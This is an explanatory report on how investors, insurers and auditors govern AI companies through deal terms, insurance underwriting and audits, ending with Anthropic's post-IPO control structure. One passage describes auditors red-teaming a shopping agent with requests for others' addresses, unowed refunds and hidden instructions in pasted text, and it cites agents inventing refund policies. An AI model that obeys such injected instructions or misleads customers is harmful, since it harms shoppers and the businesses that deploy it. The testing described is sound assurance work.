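# Investors, Insurers and Auditors as Private Governors of AI: Deal Terms, Insurance Standards and Black-Box Audits

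## How investors, insurers and auditors come to set rules for AI

Private governance means rules that private parties impose through contracts, prices, certificates or refusals to deal, whether or not a law requires them. Investors, insurers and auditors can all impose such rules on artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Although they cannot fine a company or shut it down, they have influence because it usually has to raise money, carry insurance to win large customers, and show those customers that its product works as claimed.

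In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage divides the governance of the most capable AI systems into standards for safety and security, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do. Possible incentives include investors' checks before a large deal, insurers' criteria and customers' purchasing requirements, while auditors help provide the evidence. Brundage's first choice of incentive is a federal law with fines, supplemented by private pressure.

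### What each party controls

Investors can attach conditions to the capital they supply. One common condition is a covenant, a contractual promise to do or not do something while the contract runs, such as keeping insurance in force. Another is a protective provision, which gives one class of shareholders a veto over specified company decisions. An investor has the most bargaining power before it invests, which is also when it investigates the company, a process called due diligence. Afterwards it depends largely on the rights it wrote into the deal.

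Conditions on capital can stop projects as well as shape them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many of them limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major construction projects then stalled, because bank loans often required that cover, as Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, recounts. (Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, a startup that sells AI insurance.)

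Insurers influence companies through underwriting, the decision whether to accept a risk, on what conditions and at what price. An insurer can turn a company away, raise its price, or add an exclusion, which is policy wording that removes a kind of loss from cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that it can also require particular safety practices, monitor the policyholder, and refuse a claim when the policyholder has broken the terms. Refusing cover is the bluntest of these tools. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut most tankers carrying Iranian crude off from the liability insurance that nearly all major oil ports require. Tankers that could not unload stopped taking on cargo, and Iran's exports plummeted. The think tank CSIS describes this case in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026)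 and sees a milder version coming for AI, as more than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

Auditors supply evidence but don't control funding or insurance coverage, so a damning report changes little unless an investor, insurer or customer acts on it.

### The vocabulary of insurance and assurance

The premium is the price of an insurance policy. The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays, and the policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the limit applies to what remains after the deductible, then for a loss *X*, a deductible *d* and a limit *L*, the insurer pays the smaller of *L* and *X* − *d*, and nothing when *X* is below *d*. With a $50,000 deductible and a $5 million limit, the insurer pays $250,000 of a $300,000 loss. It pays $5 million of an $8 million loss, and the policyholder pays the other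 $3 million. Insurers use deductibles partly to reduce moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

Most liability policies have a per-claim limit and an aggregate limit for the whole policy period, so the payout can depend heavily on what counts as one claim. In an example from Trout, a company with a $5 million per-claim limit suffers a data breach, and its customers file 50 lawsuits. The insurer treats the breach as a single occurrence and owes at most $5 million for all 50. The same limit could apply to claims over an AI agent, since one faulty instruction can spoil thousands of conversations.

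Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, calls the insurer that buys it the ceding company. Reinsurers help determine how much of a given risk an insurer can afford to hold, so their reluctance to cover a risk can limit the insurance available to a software firm that has never dealt with a reinsurer.

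Evaluation, audit and certification are easy to confuse. An evaluation measures how a system behaves. Testers might find, for example, that an agent invents a refund policy in 12 of 1,000 test conversations. An audit is an independent assessment of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. If the criterion allows no more than 5 invented policies per 1,000 conversations, the auditor checks how the testers obtained the figure of 12 and reports that the agent fails. Certification adds a formal statement that others can rely on. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), in *What is certification?* (2021), quotes the ISO/IEC 17000 standard's definition: a "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". An attestation is a statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. The standard's note, which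 Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, says that an attestation provides no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. A customer who wants compensation when a certified product fails also needs a contract term, an insurance policy or a legal claim.

### One company and its customer-service agent

Suppose a company of forty people sells retailers and airlines an AI agent that answers their customers' questions. The company rents the underlying model from a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The retailers and airlines are deployers, organisations that use an AI system in their own products or operations.

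The company wants to raise $20 million. The investor's lawyers read its sales contracts and find a promise to compensate one retailer for losses that the agent causes. A single bad leak of customer data could cost the company much of the investment, so the investor adds a covenant to the deal requiring the company to carry liability insurance.

The company then applies for insurance. According to Trout, a technology errors and omissions policy might pay if a negligently built agent gives wrong information or makes a transaction that breaches a contract. Commercial general liability insurance covers bodily injury and damage to physical property, and a cyber policy covers matters such as data breaches. A company practically needs the last two to sell to large businesses. The underwriter cannot tell from an application form how often the company's agent makes mistakes, so the underwriter asks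 for test results.

When a company seeks insurance for an AI agent that serves shoppers, an auditor's testers send the agent thousands of messages in which they ask for another shopper's address, demand refunds that nobody owes, or hide instructions inside pasted text. If the agent grants too many of those refunds, the company changes the software so that a person must approve any refund above $100, and the auditor repeats the tests. The $100 rule then applies to every conversation the agent has, although it came from a request for insurance and not from a legislature.

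Next, the retailer's purchasing department asks for the certificate and proof of insurance before it signs. CSIS says it is "utterly routine" for business customers to refuse suppliers who cannot prove they have the relevant cover. The sales that follow are the ones the investor was hoping for from the start.

Parts of this sequence have already happened. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents for customer support and other business tasks, reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories and earned a certificate under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1. It says it then used the certificate to obtain an insurance policy covering what the agents do. It advertises both to large customers, and tells them that agents built on its platform start up to 75 per cent of the way to their own certificate. Because this is a sales announcement that doesn't say how many tests the agents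 failed, it is better evidence of how testing, certification and insurance connect than of how safe the agents are. A single business can also provide several of these steps. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC would offer the standard, the audits and the liability cover together, at prices that reflect how safe the system is.

Insurers often set no rules for AI. Many business policies don't mention it, and insurers may never ask about it. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market in mid-2025, it found that "little data on AI usage is currently collected during underwriting", according to CSIS. Some insurers have since begun to ask. Underwriters at Beazley, for example, now require answers to structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover.

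### Why liability underlies the chain

Each request in the example began with somebody's worry about having to pay damages. If no court would ever make the company pay for a wrong answer or a leak, a liability policy would have nothing to cover, the underwriter would not need test results, and the investor would have one less reason to read the contracts. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, argues that without liability rules, insurers cannot price AI risk and private oversight has "no consequence attached to its findings". Both favour licensed private verifiers, a scheme that depends on government action. "Cannot" is a little too strong, since specialist insurers already sell AI cover while the law is unsettled. It is more defensible to say that unclear law makes prices rough and leads insurers to focus on the courts.

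In the 1910s, American states passed workers' compensation laws that made employers liable for workplace injuries. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. Machinery and working practices were also improving in those years, so the figure does not isolate the insurers' effect. But the decline is consistent with the idea that insurers work to prevent injuries when the law makes clear that their policyholders will have to pay.

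Contracts can move liability from one company to another. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap its total liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months. If our forty-person company paid OpenAI $200,000 last year and a flaw in the model costs it $3 million, it can recover at most $200,000. Intellectual property claims are an exception, because OpenAI and several rivals indemnify their customers against them. For most other harms, the incentive to insure and test falls on companies further down the supply chain.

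Liability also does less to deter a company that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages it might owe. A startup with $3 million in the bank loses the same $3 million whether it causes $5 million of harm or $500 million. Requiring insurance, whether by law or at an investor's demand, is one way to make the company take the larger harm into account, at least up to the policy limit.

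Some insurance pays out without a lawsuit. Munich Re sells a policy that pays when an AI model's accuracy falls below a level agreed in advance. Fire insurance works the same way, since the owner of a burnt warehouse suffers the loss directly.

### Fire insurers and the building code

Fire insurance is the usual precedent for private rules that became law. Lenders in nineteenth-century America required the businesses they financed to carry it. A fire in 1835 destroyed New York's business district and bankrupted 23 of the city's 26 fire insurers, according to the historian Dalit Baranoff. Seventy-five companies formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters in 1866, mainly to fix prices, but members soon undercut one another. The Chicago fire of 1871 ruined 68 insurers and the Boston fire of 1872 another 32. In 1877 the Board left prices to local agents and turned to fire prevention and statistics.

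Insurers did not consistently reward safe building after that. In 1904, when fire destroyed more than 1,500 buildings in Baltimore, insurance rates typically gave owners no credit for fire-resistant construction, according to *Conflagration in Baltimore* (Rhodes, 2015). Some local boards had tried such pricing, but many executives saw no gain in prevention as long as they could raise rates after each disaster. Raising rates became harder as policyholders fought the increases, more states passed laws against price-fixing, and competition grew from factory mutuals, groups of industrial companies that insured one another.

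The Board published a model building code in 1905, a text that any city could enact as its own law. It also sent engineers to inspect 55 large cities. Within eighteen months of their first report, 43 of those cities had spent a total of $5 million on their fire defences, according to Crawford and Goh (2025), in *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management*. Money was part of the motive. Insurers graded each city's defences to help set its rates, and after a New York legislative inquiry that began in 1910 they started offering whole communities lower rates in return for passing a building code. (They also funded Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products.)

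It is less clear how quickly the code itself spread. Crawford and Goh write that many municipalities adopted it, in whole or with changes. But at a 1918 meeting the Board's representative, Ira Woolson, put the number of cities at "about eight or nine" (transcript reprinted in Schulte 2013, *Fire Protection History-Part 187*). Woolson said a city needed at least two years to pass a code, and sometimes two or three times as long, because some provision always offended a council member. The two accounts are compatible if most cities borrowed from the text without enacting it whole. Woolson also saw the code's influence in the codes cities were then drafting, and forty schools of architecture and engineering were teaching from it.

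Building officials' organisations later wrote their own model codes. Private bodies still draft the codes, which bind nobody until a government enacts them. Oklahoma's *Adopted Building Codes* lists model codes that the state adopts by reference and then amends. Every US state has now adopted at least one code from the International Code Council in some form, according to the American Wood Council's *Codes Adoption Map*. Insurers still grade how strictly communities enforce these codes and price accordingly. The slow pace of this precedent is discouraging for AI. The Board produced its model code almost forty years after its founding, and thirteen years later its own engineer could count only a handful of adoptions.

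### Deployers, vendors and frontier developers

The three levers do not work equally well on every company, and evidence from one setting may not carry over to another.

Deployers answer for what their AI systems tell the public, usually without being able to inspect the underlying model. The sums can be trivial, as when false information from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. Insurers influence deployers mostly when their ordinary business policies come up for renewal. Deployers can also influence vendors by choosing which ones to buy from.

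Ordinary AI vendors, such as the forty-person company above, are the most exposed to investors, insurers and auditors. They need outside capital, their customers want proof of insurance, and few buyers know them well enough to assume their products are safe. Specialist insurers offer them meaningful cover, up to $25 million or $50 million per company.

Those amounts are small for frontier developers. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and is paying it from its own funds. An insurer that covers so little of a developer's exposure has little leverage. The richest developers can also insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent, and Trout judges it extremely unlikely that an extra $20 billion liability would leave Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon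 unable to pay. Customers have limited leverage too. Large deployers report that, with only a handful of frontier models to choose from, they accept liability terms they would refuse from any other kind of supplier. Trout also warns that the limits and exclusions in ordinary policies leave the economy largely uninsured against the worst losses experts fear from frontier AI, such as those from a biological attack, and that insurers have not priced the exposure that remains. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes separate instruments for these worst losses, potentially including government backstops and an insurer owned jointly by the developers.

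## Writing AI governance terms into a financing or an acquisition

In a financing or an acquisition, lawyers for the investor or buyer first investigate the company. The parties then sign an agreement, the company meets any agreed conditions, and at closing the investor or buyer pays and receives shares. The money in a financing goes to the company, which carries on under the same people, while the money in an acquisition goes to the old owners, who may have spent it by the time a problem appears.

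Law firms supply most of the public evidence on AI deal terms, and they write partly to attract clients. Trade associations publish model contracts, which show exact wording but not which terms parties keep after negotiation.

### Due diligence

When lawyers investigate the forty-person company that sells customer-service agents, they ask whether it tuned its agent on shoppers' conversations and whether the retailers agreed to that. They also ask for test results, records of past incidents, and a list of places where the company sells, since each may have its own AI law. According to Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025*, buyers now also commonly ask about AI policies, inventories of tools, data flows, bias audits and reliance on vendors. Foley Hoag's *M&AI* adds the tools that employees use without permission, which can leak private data.

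Three Quarles & Brady lawyers write in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Risks to M&A Deals Require Early Planning and Model Testing* (2026) that buyers increasingly demand a "pedigree log" of every dataset and fine-tuning weight. If the seller cannot produce a verifiable history, the buyer may treat the model as impaired from the outset. The lawyers describe a trend they have observed but give no figures on how common it is. The forty-person company could produce a log for its own tuning data, but not for the frontier model it rents.

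Due diligence makes a company assemble its records and sometimes leads it to fix problems before anyone else sees them. Orrick's *Part 2* (2026) advises startups to audit their training data, systems and outputs before they negotiate. But the investor cannot compel honest answers at this stage. It can only walk away, which is a weak threat when other investors want the deal. If its lawyers find a problem, the company has no duty to the investor to fix it unless the contract creates one.

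### Warranties

A warranty is a contractual statement that a fact is true, such as "the company has the right to use its training data". If the statement is false, the other side can claim damages. The usual term in American contracts is "representations and warranties". The company protects itself by listing exceptions in a disclosure schedule. For example, if it has to warrant that no AI error has cost a customer more than $10,000, it must disclose that a retailer using its AI agent lost $40,000 when the agent gave refunds in error. The investor may find that disclosure more useful than a right to sue.

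The best-known American template comes from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), which had added a warranty on generative AI by April 2024. Day Pitney's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Representations and Warranties Emerge in Venture Financing Transactions* (2024) paraphrases its three parts:

- The company uses generative AI tools in compliance with licences, agreements and laws.
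- It does not enter trade secrets, confidential information or sensitive personal information into a tool whose provider uses such inputs for training or to improve its services.
- It has not used the tools to develop proprietary work in a way that it believes would materially affect its ownership.

This wording mainly protects the investor against legal trouble and lost intellectual property, and it barely addresses whether the company's own product might harm a shopper.

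The British Venture Capital Association (BVCA) took a broader approach in 2025. Its warranties cover all AI and machine learning, according to *Part 1* (2026) by Orrick, a law firm that sat on the BVCA's working group. They explicitly address web scraping and the origin of data, refer to the EU AI Act, and require governance policies and documentation. They also require that the company's systems cause no harm and produce no inaccurate or biased results.

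No company with a chatbot could honestly give that last promise without exceptions. An agent that answers thousands of shoppers will sometimes be wrong, so the company has to negotiate the promise away or disclose so many exceptions that little of it remains. It could more easily warrant a result on a named test, which the investor could also check, for example that the agent invented a refund policy in no more than 5 of 1,000 conversations.

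Softer wording has the opposite weakness. The BVCA template lets a company choose to promise compliance with AI laws only "as far as the Company is aware". A founder who never asked where a contractor got its data could sign that comfortably, unless the contract also required the founder to ask. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Updates to the model documents* notes that the BVCA did require reasonable enquiry of certain individuals. The American warranty on ownership has a similar gap, because it depends on what the company believes.

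Some warranties also bind the investor. In October 2025 the NVCA added statements about US rules on investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, and on foreign access to sensitive data. Both sides must make these statements, according to Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025), so a fund with an undisclosed Chinese owner could itself be in breach.

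Figures on how often parties agree to AI-specific warranties are hard to find. Wertman (2025), in *M&A targets can't avoid AI disclosure much longer*, draws on software that tracks deal terms and reports that companies being acquired "frequently" make statements about AI, but gives no percentage. Some of these companies deny using AI at all, while others describe full governance frameworks. The law firm Wachtell also sees a trend towards AI-specific warranties, but thinks standard intellectual property warranties may already cover many of the issues, according to *Acquisition Agreements* (2025), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog.

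Large surveys of deals have focused on topics other than AI terms. *Six Key Findings From the 2026 M&A Deal Terms Study* (Wallen, 2026) summarises data on more than 2,300 acquisitions under headings such as valuation, escrows and insurance, none of which concern AI terms. CMS's *European M&A Study 2026* (2026) reports a 60 per cent figure for AI, but it refers to lawyers' use of AI tools.

### Conditions before closing

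A closing condition lets a buyer refuse to complete the deal if the seller has not met a requirement in time. The Quarles & Brady lawyers advise buyers to make licence checks and compliance documents closing conditions. They also report that buyers in AI-heavy deals are negotiating "technical walk rights", which let them terminate the deal if an audit finds that nobody can verify a model's origins or that its basic licences are defective.

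The buyer can enforce such a condition by not paying, though the seller may sue. The seller therefore has a strong reason to license the data, or replace it and retrain the model, while it still owns the company.

The case for conditions is that damages may not make up for a lost model. The lawyers warn that a buyer could face an injunction or even be forced to destroy the asset it bought. Anthropic's copyright settlement is a partial example. As they describe it, the settlement required a payment and the destruction of the infringing datasets, but not the destruction of any models.

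Conditions can be too vague to work. "An audit satisfactory to the buyer" lets the buyer use a trivial finding to reopen the price, and "no material licensing problem" can lead to an argument about what is material. It is easier to tell whether the forty-person company has shown its investor a signed insurance policy before the investor transfers the $20 million. A buyer may also waive a condition if it fears losing the company to a competitor.

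### Covenants after closing

Warranties mostly describe a company at signing or closing. To influence what the company does afterward, the investor needs a covenant. An investor could ask the forty-person company for the example covenants below, which do not come from a signed deal.

| Covenant | What the company must do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safety policy | Follow the policy attached to the contract and get consent before weakening it | If the contract requires only "a policy", the company can rewrite it the day after closing |
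| Allow audits | Give an outside auditor specified access once a year and after any serious incident | "Reasonable access" lets the company dispute each request, and the contract may not say who pays |
| Report incidents | Tell the investor within 72 hours of any data leak or any error costing a customer over $10,000 | The company controls the records, so the investor may never learn of an unreported incident |
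| Carry insurance | Keep a policy that expressly covers AI losses up to a stated amount and send proof each year | A policy with an AI exclusion satisfies a clause that asks only for "liability insurance" |

Normally only the parties to the contract can enforce these promises, so a shopper whose address the agent leaks can't sue under it. The investor can sue, but a late incident report may not have caused it a loss that a court could measure. The investor is therefore better protected if the contract sets the consequence in advance, such as an audit at the company's expense.

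Published templates contain only terms loosely related to these covenants. The UK model shareholders' agreement has included company undertakings on environmental, social and governance matters since 2023, according to Legal 500's *MH guidance on BVCA new model documents Feb 2023* (2023). The NVCA's October 2025 documents encourage but do not require companies to adopt policies on matters such as harassment and whistleblowing. A whistleblowing policy could help reveal AI incidents, although these policies mainly concern how companies treat their staff.

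The general insurance clause in NVCA's *Stock Purchase Agreement* (2020) requires little. The company states that it has enough insurance to replace damaged property, covering "such casualties as would be reasonable and customary for companies like the Company". A company with fire insurance and no AI cover could probably sign that. A drafting note reads, "Add specific coverages if concerned." The clause is also a warranty, so it does not by itself oblige the company to renew the policy.

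Lenders have traditionally relied on covenants too, but AI has so far changed their standard terms little. In *The Term Sheet That Didn’t Change (And Why That’s the Story)*, Devanshi reports on interviews that the venture firm Thomvest held with large technology lenders. Their term sheets, which summarise the main terms of a loan, had barely changed since 2021, and early-stage loans carried no financial covenants. Devanshi predicts more specific clauses on model weights and training data.

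### Control rights and bargaining power

An investor can also bargain for a say in decisions that nobody has foreseen. A director it appoints to the board can ask why the company skipped a test before a release, but the other directors can outvote that director, who also owes duties to the company. Information rights cover specified documents, usually accounts and budgets, so the investor has to ask for incident reports separately. Protective provisions typically let the investor veto matters such as a sale of the company, and the parties could add a veto over any weakening of the safety policy.

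Later financing rounds can dilute an investor's veto over changes to a company's safety policy. Suppose the first investor holds all 4 million preferred shares, a class with special rights such as being paid first in a sale. The company may not weaken its safety policy unless the holders of a majority of the preferred shares agree. The company then sells 6 million more preferred shares to new investors. The first investor now holds 40 per cent of the class, and the new investors can approve a weaker policy without its consent. A veto reserved for the first investor's own series of shares would remain in force, unless the new investors make its removal a condition of investing.

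Investors in the most sought-after AI companies may not get these rights. The law firm Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (May 2026) describes founders who control the board and hold shares with ten votes each. Some can also veto acquisitions, future financings and changes of direction as common stockholders. Investors' vetoes are shrinking. An investor may be able to block a sale only if the sale would return less than an agreed multiple of its investment. If the investor put in $50 million and the multiple is three, it cannot block a sale that pays it $150 million or more, even if the buyer plans to scrap the safety policy.

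Goodwin says these terms were available before, but founders now ask for more of them at once and in earlier rounds. It says the shift is confined to "a narrow slice of the market". Standard terms, including investor-friendly protective provisions, remain the norm elsewhere. But Goodwin thinks terms from prominent deals could spread, because other founders' lawyers will cite them.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, is an extreme case of founder control. Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*, relays a report in The Information that, under a planned $2 billion financing, Murati's board vote would equal all the other votes combined, plus one. On a board with four other directors, she would have five votes and could outvote them all.

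Don Butler, a venture investor at Thomvest, told Garfinkle why others might accept this. If the startup disappointed, a large company might still buy the team for roughly what investors had put in, and if it succeeded, the investors would own part of the next Google. Another venture investor, Nnamdi Okike, expected the arrangement to stay rare because it defeats the purpose of a board. Garfinkle notes that later investors may bring back ordinary terms if the company performs poorly.

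Founder control is not always bad for safety, since it also lets a cautious founder delay a release that investors want. But it leaves little for investors to enforce if the founder is the one in a hurry. (OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual share structures of their own.)

### Enforcing promises in a financing

Suing over a false warranty is awkward for an investor because it may have to sue a company it partly owns. Since 2023, the UK model documents have had only the company give warranties, although many investors still require founders to stand behind them, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. Say an investor pays $20 million for 20 per cent of the forty-person company and later wins $5 million because a warranty about its data was false. The payment reduces the value of the investor's own shares by about $1 million, leaving it $4 million better off before legal costs. But the company loses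 a quarter of the money it raised, which an investor that still believes in the business will seldom want.

Investors can avoid the lawsuit by staging their payments. Foley & Lardner describe a $10 million round in which the investor pays half at once and half when the company reaches a milestone. The law firm's examples of milestones are revenue targets, product launches and drug approvals, but a safety test could also be one. The forty-person company might receive $10 million at closing and the other $10 million once outside testers find no more than 5 invented refund policies in 1,000 conversations.

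The parties then have to settle who runs the test, which version of the agent counts, and what happens if the investor's own vetoes delay the work. Foley & Lardner say disputes rise with these structures and recommend "objective, auditable criteria". The NVCA's optional wording also protects the company by converting an investor's preferred shares into common shares if the investor fails to pay what it owes. Even with a clear milestone, an investor may hesitate to withhold the second $10 million if the company fails the test with two months of cash left, because doing so could destroy the value of the first $10 million.

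### A $200 million acquisition with a doubtful dataset

A buyer agrees to pay $200 million for an AI company. The buyer's lawyers discover that the company trained its model on a dataset whose owner may sue, and they estimate a 10 per cent chance of a $60 million loss. The expected loss is 0.10 × $60 million, or $6 million. The seller has promised to reimburse the buyer (an indemnity), but only up to $20 million. If the claim succeeds, the buyer bears the other $40 million, so its own expected loss is 0.10 × $40 million, or $4 million.

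The buyer could ask for a special indemnity, which covers one named risk and has its own cap. It could instead ask for an escrow, in which a neutral third party holds part of the price for an agreed period, or for a lower price. The table shows the buyer's gain or loss on the dataset under each arrangement, assuming that the existing indemnity covers the claim and the seller can pay it.

| Arrangement | No claim | $60 million claim | Average |
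|---|---|---|---|
| Existing indemnity, capped at $20 million | $0 | −$40 million | −$4 million |
| Special indemnity of up to $60 million | $0 | $0, if the seller can pay | $0 |
| Existing indemnity plus $40 million in escrow | $0 | $0, if the claim comes before the escrow ends | $0 |
| Existing indemnity plus a $4 million price cut | +$4 million | −$36 million | $0 |

On average the price cut is as good as the others, but it gives the buyer only $4 million towards a possible $40 million loss. A large technology company could absorb the loss, but a smaller buyer might not survive it. A price cut does have the advantage that the buyer holds the money from the start and never has to collect it from the seller.

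A special indemnity protects the buyer only if the buyer can collect from the seller. If the seller is an investment fund that has already paid out the proceeds, or fifty former shareholders in several countries, the buyer may struggle to collect $60 million. The escrow solves this by setting the money aside, but the seller gives up returns in the meantime. If it could have earned five percentage points a year more elsewhere, holding back $40 million for two years costs it $4 million, as much as the expected loss the escrow covers. The escrow also wouldn't help the buyer if the dataset's owner sued in the third year, after the money had gone to the seller.

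The two sides may also disagree about the odds. If the seller thinks the chance of a claim is only 2 per cent, it will value the buyer's uncovered risk at $800,000 and resist a $4 million price cut. It should be more willing to offer a special indemnity, since it thinks it is unlikely to have to pay. If it refuses that too, the buyer has some reason to doubt the 2 per cent estimate, although the seller may simply want no further liability after the sale.

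Both calculations leave out the chance that a court stops the buyer from using the model. If the model accounts for most of the $200 million, a $60 million indemnity would not cover the loss. Replacing the data and retraining before closing may then be better, and would also be cheaper on average if it cost less than $6 million and removed the liability for past use.

### Insuring the warranties

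Buyers often take out representation and warranty insurance (RWI), known in Britain as warranty and indemnity insurance, which pays them when a warranty in the acquisition agreement proves untrue. Business Law Today's *Announcing the ABA’s 2025 Private Target Mergers & Acquisitions Deal Points Study* reports that 63 per cent of deals in the American Bar Association study referred to RWI. The *Reps and Warranties Reference Guide* (2024), from the broker Vanbridge, gives the example of a $100 million deal with $10 million of cover, for about $290,000 in premium and underwriting costs.

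That policy probably would not cover the doubtful dataset, because the buyer already knows about it. Insurers want to cover the "truly unknown" (Woodruff Sawyer, *Reps and Warranties*, 2022), so they examine the quality of the buyer's due diligence. For known problems, the parties may use a special indemnity from the seller (Kennedys, *Negotiating transaction documents in 2026*, 2026).

The insurer can still affect how carefully the buyer investigates AI. Kennedys report underwriters join due diligence calls and negotiate policy wording directly with the lawyers. Morrison Foerster say underwriters are asking for more detail on data sources, model governance and internal controls. A buyer that had planned to skip these subjects may have to investigate them to get its policy.

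Fasken's *When AI meets RWI in M&A* (2026) predicts that insurers may exclude a single known problem, such as one with a particular dataset. If the due diligence record is incomplete, they may try to exclude all losses from the target's development, use or performance of AI. If the exclusion defines AI loosely, it might also remove cover for ordinary software.

It is not clear how common such exclusions are. Morrison Foerster says some insurers are beginning to consider them, and Foley Hoag says they are starting to appear. But Gallagher's *Global M&A Insurance 2025 Review and 2026 Outlook* finds that insurers are applying fewer exclusions overall, and DAC Beachcroft's *Transactional Liability Predictions 2026* (2025) reports that some insurers are developing tailored cover for AI risks. Competition for business may be discouraging insurers from using these exclusions.

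Insurers can also learn little about AI risk from past claims. Recamara reports in *W&I claims hit $650 million as financial statement breaches drive severity surge* that insurers paid nearly $650 million to clients of the broker Marsh in 2025. Kennedys' list of the costliest broken warranties includes financial statements, major contracts and compliance with laws. It has no separate entry for AI, though a data-rights problem could fall under compliance with laws.

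An AI exclusion matters more because insured buyers usually ask the seller for less protection. Escrows and indemnity caps are typically "drastically lower" in deals with this insurance, according to Seyfarth's *2025 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2025). If a buyer accepts a $1 million escrow because it expects $20 million of insurance, and then finds that the policy excludes AI, it may be able to recover only the $1 million for a breach of the seller's AI warranties. To avoid this, the buyer has to see the exclusions while it can still negotiate a larger indemnity.

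## What shareholders can enforce at OpenAI, Anthropic and listed companies

Venture investors negotiate their own contracts, but the rights of someone who buys shares on a stock exchange depend on the company's state-filed charter and on corporate and securities law. The size of a stake is a poor guide to the holder's power. After Anthropic's listing, Google owned 13.4 per cent of the company but could not vote for any of its directors.

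To find out who controls a company, it helps to read its charter alongside its prospectus, the document that describes the company to people buying its shares. The most useful passages cover who elects and can remove each director, because directors appoint the chief executive and oversee management. Others cover who can block a sale or a change to the charter, and who can sue. The contracts attached to the filing also matter, because a side agreement can require a shareholder to vote a certain way or include promises to a supplier that aren't in the charter.

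### Anthropic's five classes of shares

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its filing for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share, 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total | Yes |
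| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, the Founder LLC | One share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share that elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few listed matters | No |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, the general vote elects three of the company's seven directors and the trust elects the other four. The founders therefore choose only three directors, however many votes they hold.

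Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish an outside audit of its safety tests every year. If every Class A vote is for the proposal and the founders vote their Class F share against it, it loses 50.1% to 49.9%. Selling more Class A shares does not change the result, because the founders' percentage is fixed. Anthropic warns buyers that they generally cannot affect any vote "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

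An exception applies when a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share. Its votes then generally follow the Class A result. If three founders favour the audit, three oppose it and one abstains, for example, a 70 to 30 split among Class A shares becomes a 70 to 30 split overall. Even then, the founders can vote their own Class A shares. They own about 240 million each, or about 1.7 billion in all, which is more than the 1.127 billion sold in the offering.

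The trust is meant to be independent of both groups. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They choose their own successors after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. In October the trustees were the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and a fifth seat was empty. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence a model's release mainly through the directors they pick.

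In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also describes the trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. There is some support for that description, since none of the four trustees is known mainly for technical work on AI. However, a trustee who cannot judge a safety test can still appoint a director who can.

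The founders' power ends with their Class F share, which expires once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public shareholders would then have more say over three seats, but they could not fill them all at once. The board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. The trust's share has no expiry date.

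### What the November 2026 offering changed

Before the listing, the board also had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, works out who had elected each director. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors holding voting preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant.

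The trust kept its four board seats in the offering, but the investors lost their seat. The third seat outside the trust's control is now elected by the general vote, in which the founders hold a majority. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had asked its shareholders to approve the founders' new powers, so investors who had bargained for a board seat had a chance to object before giving it up.

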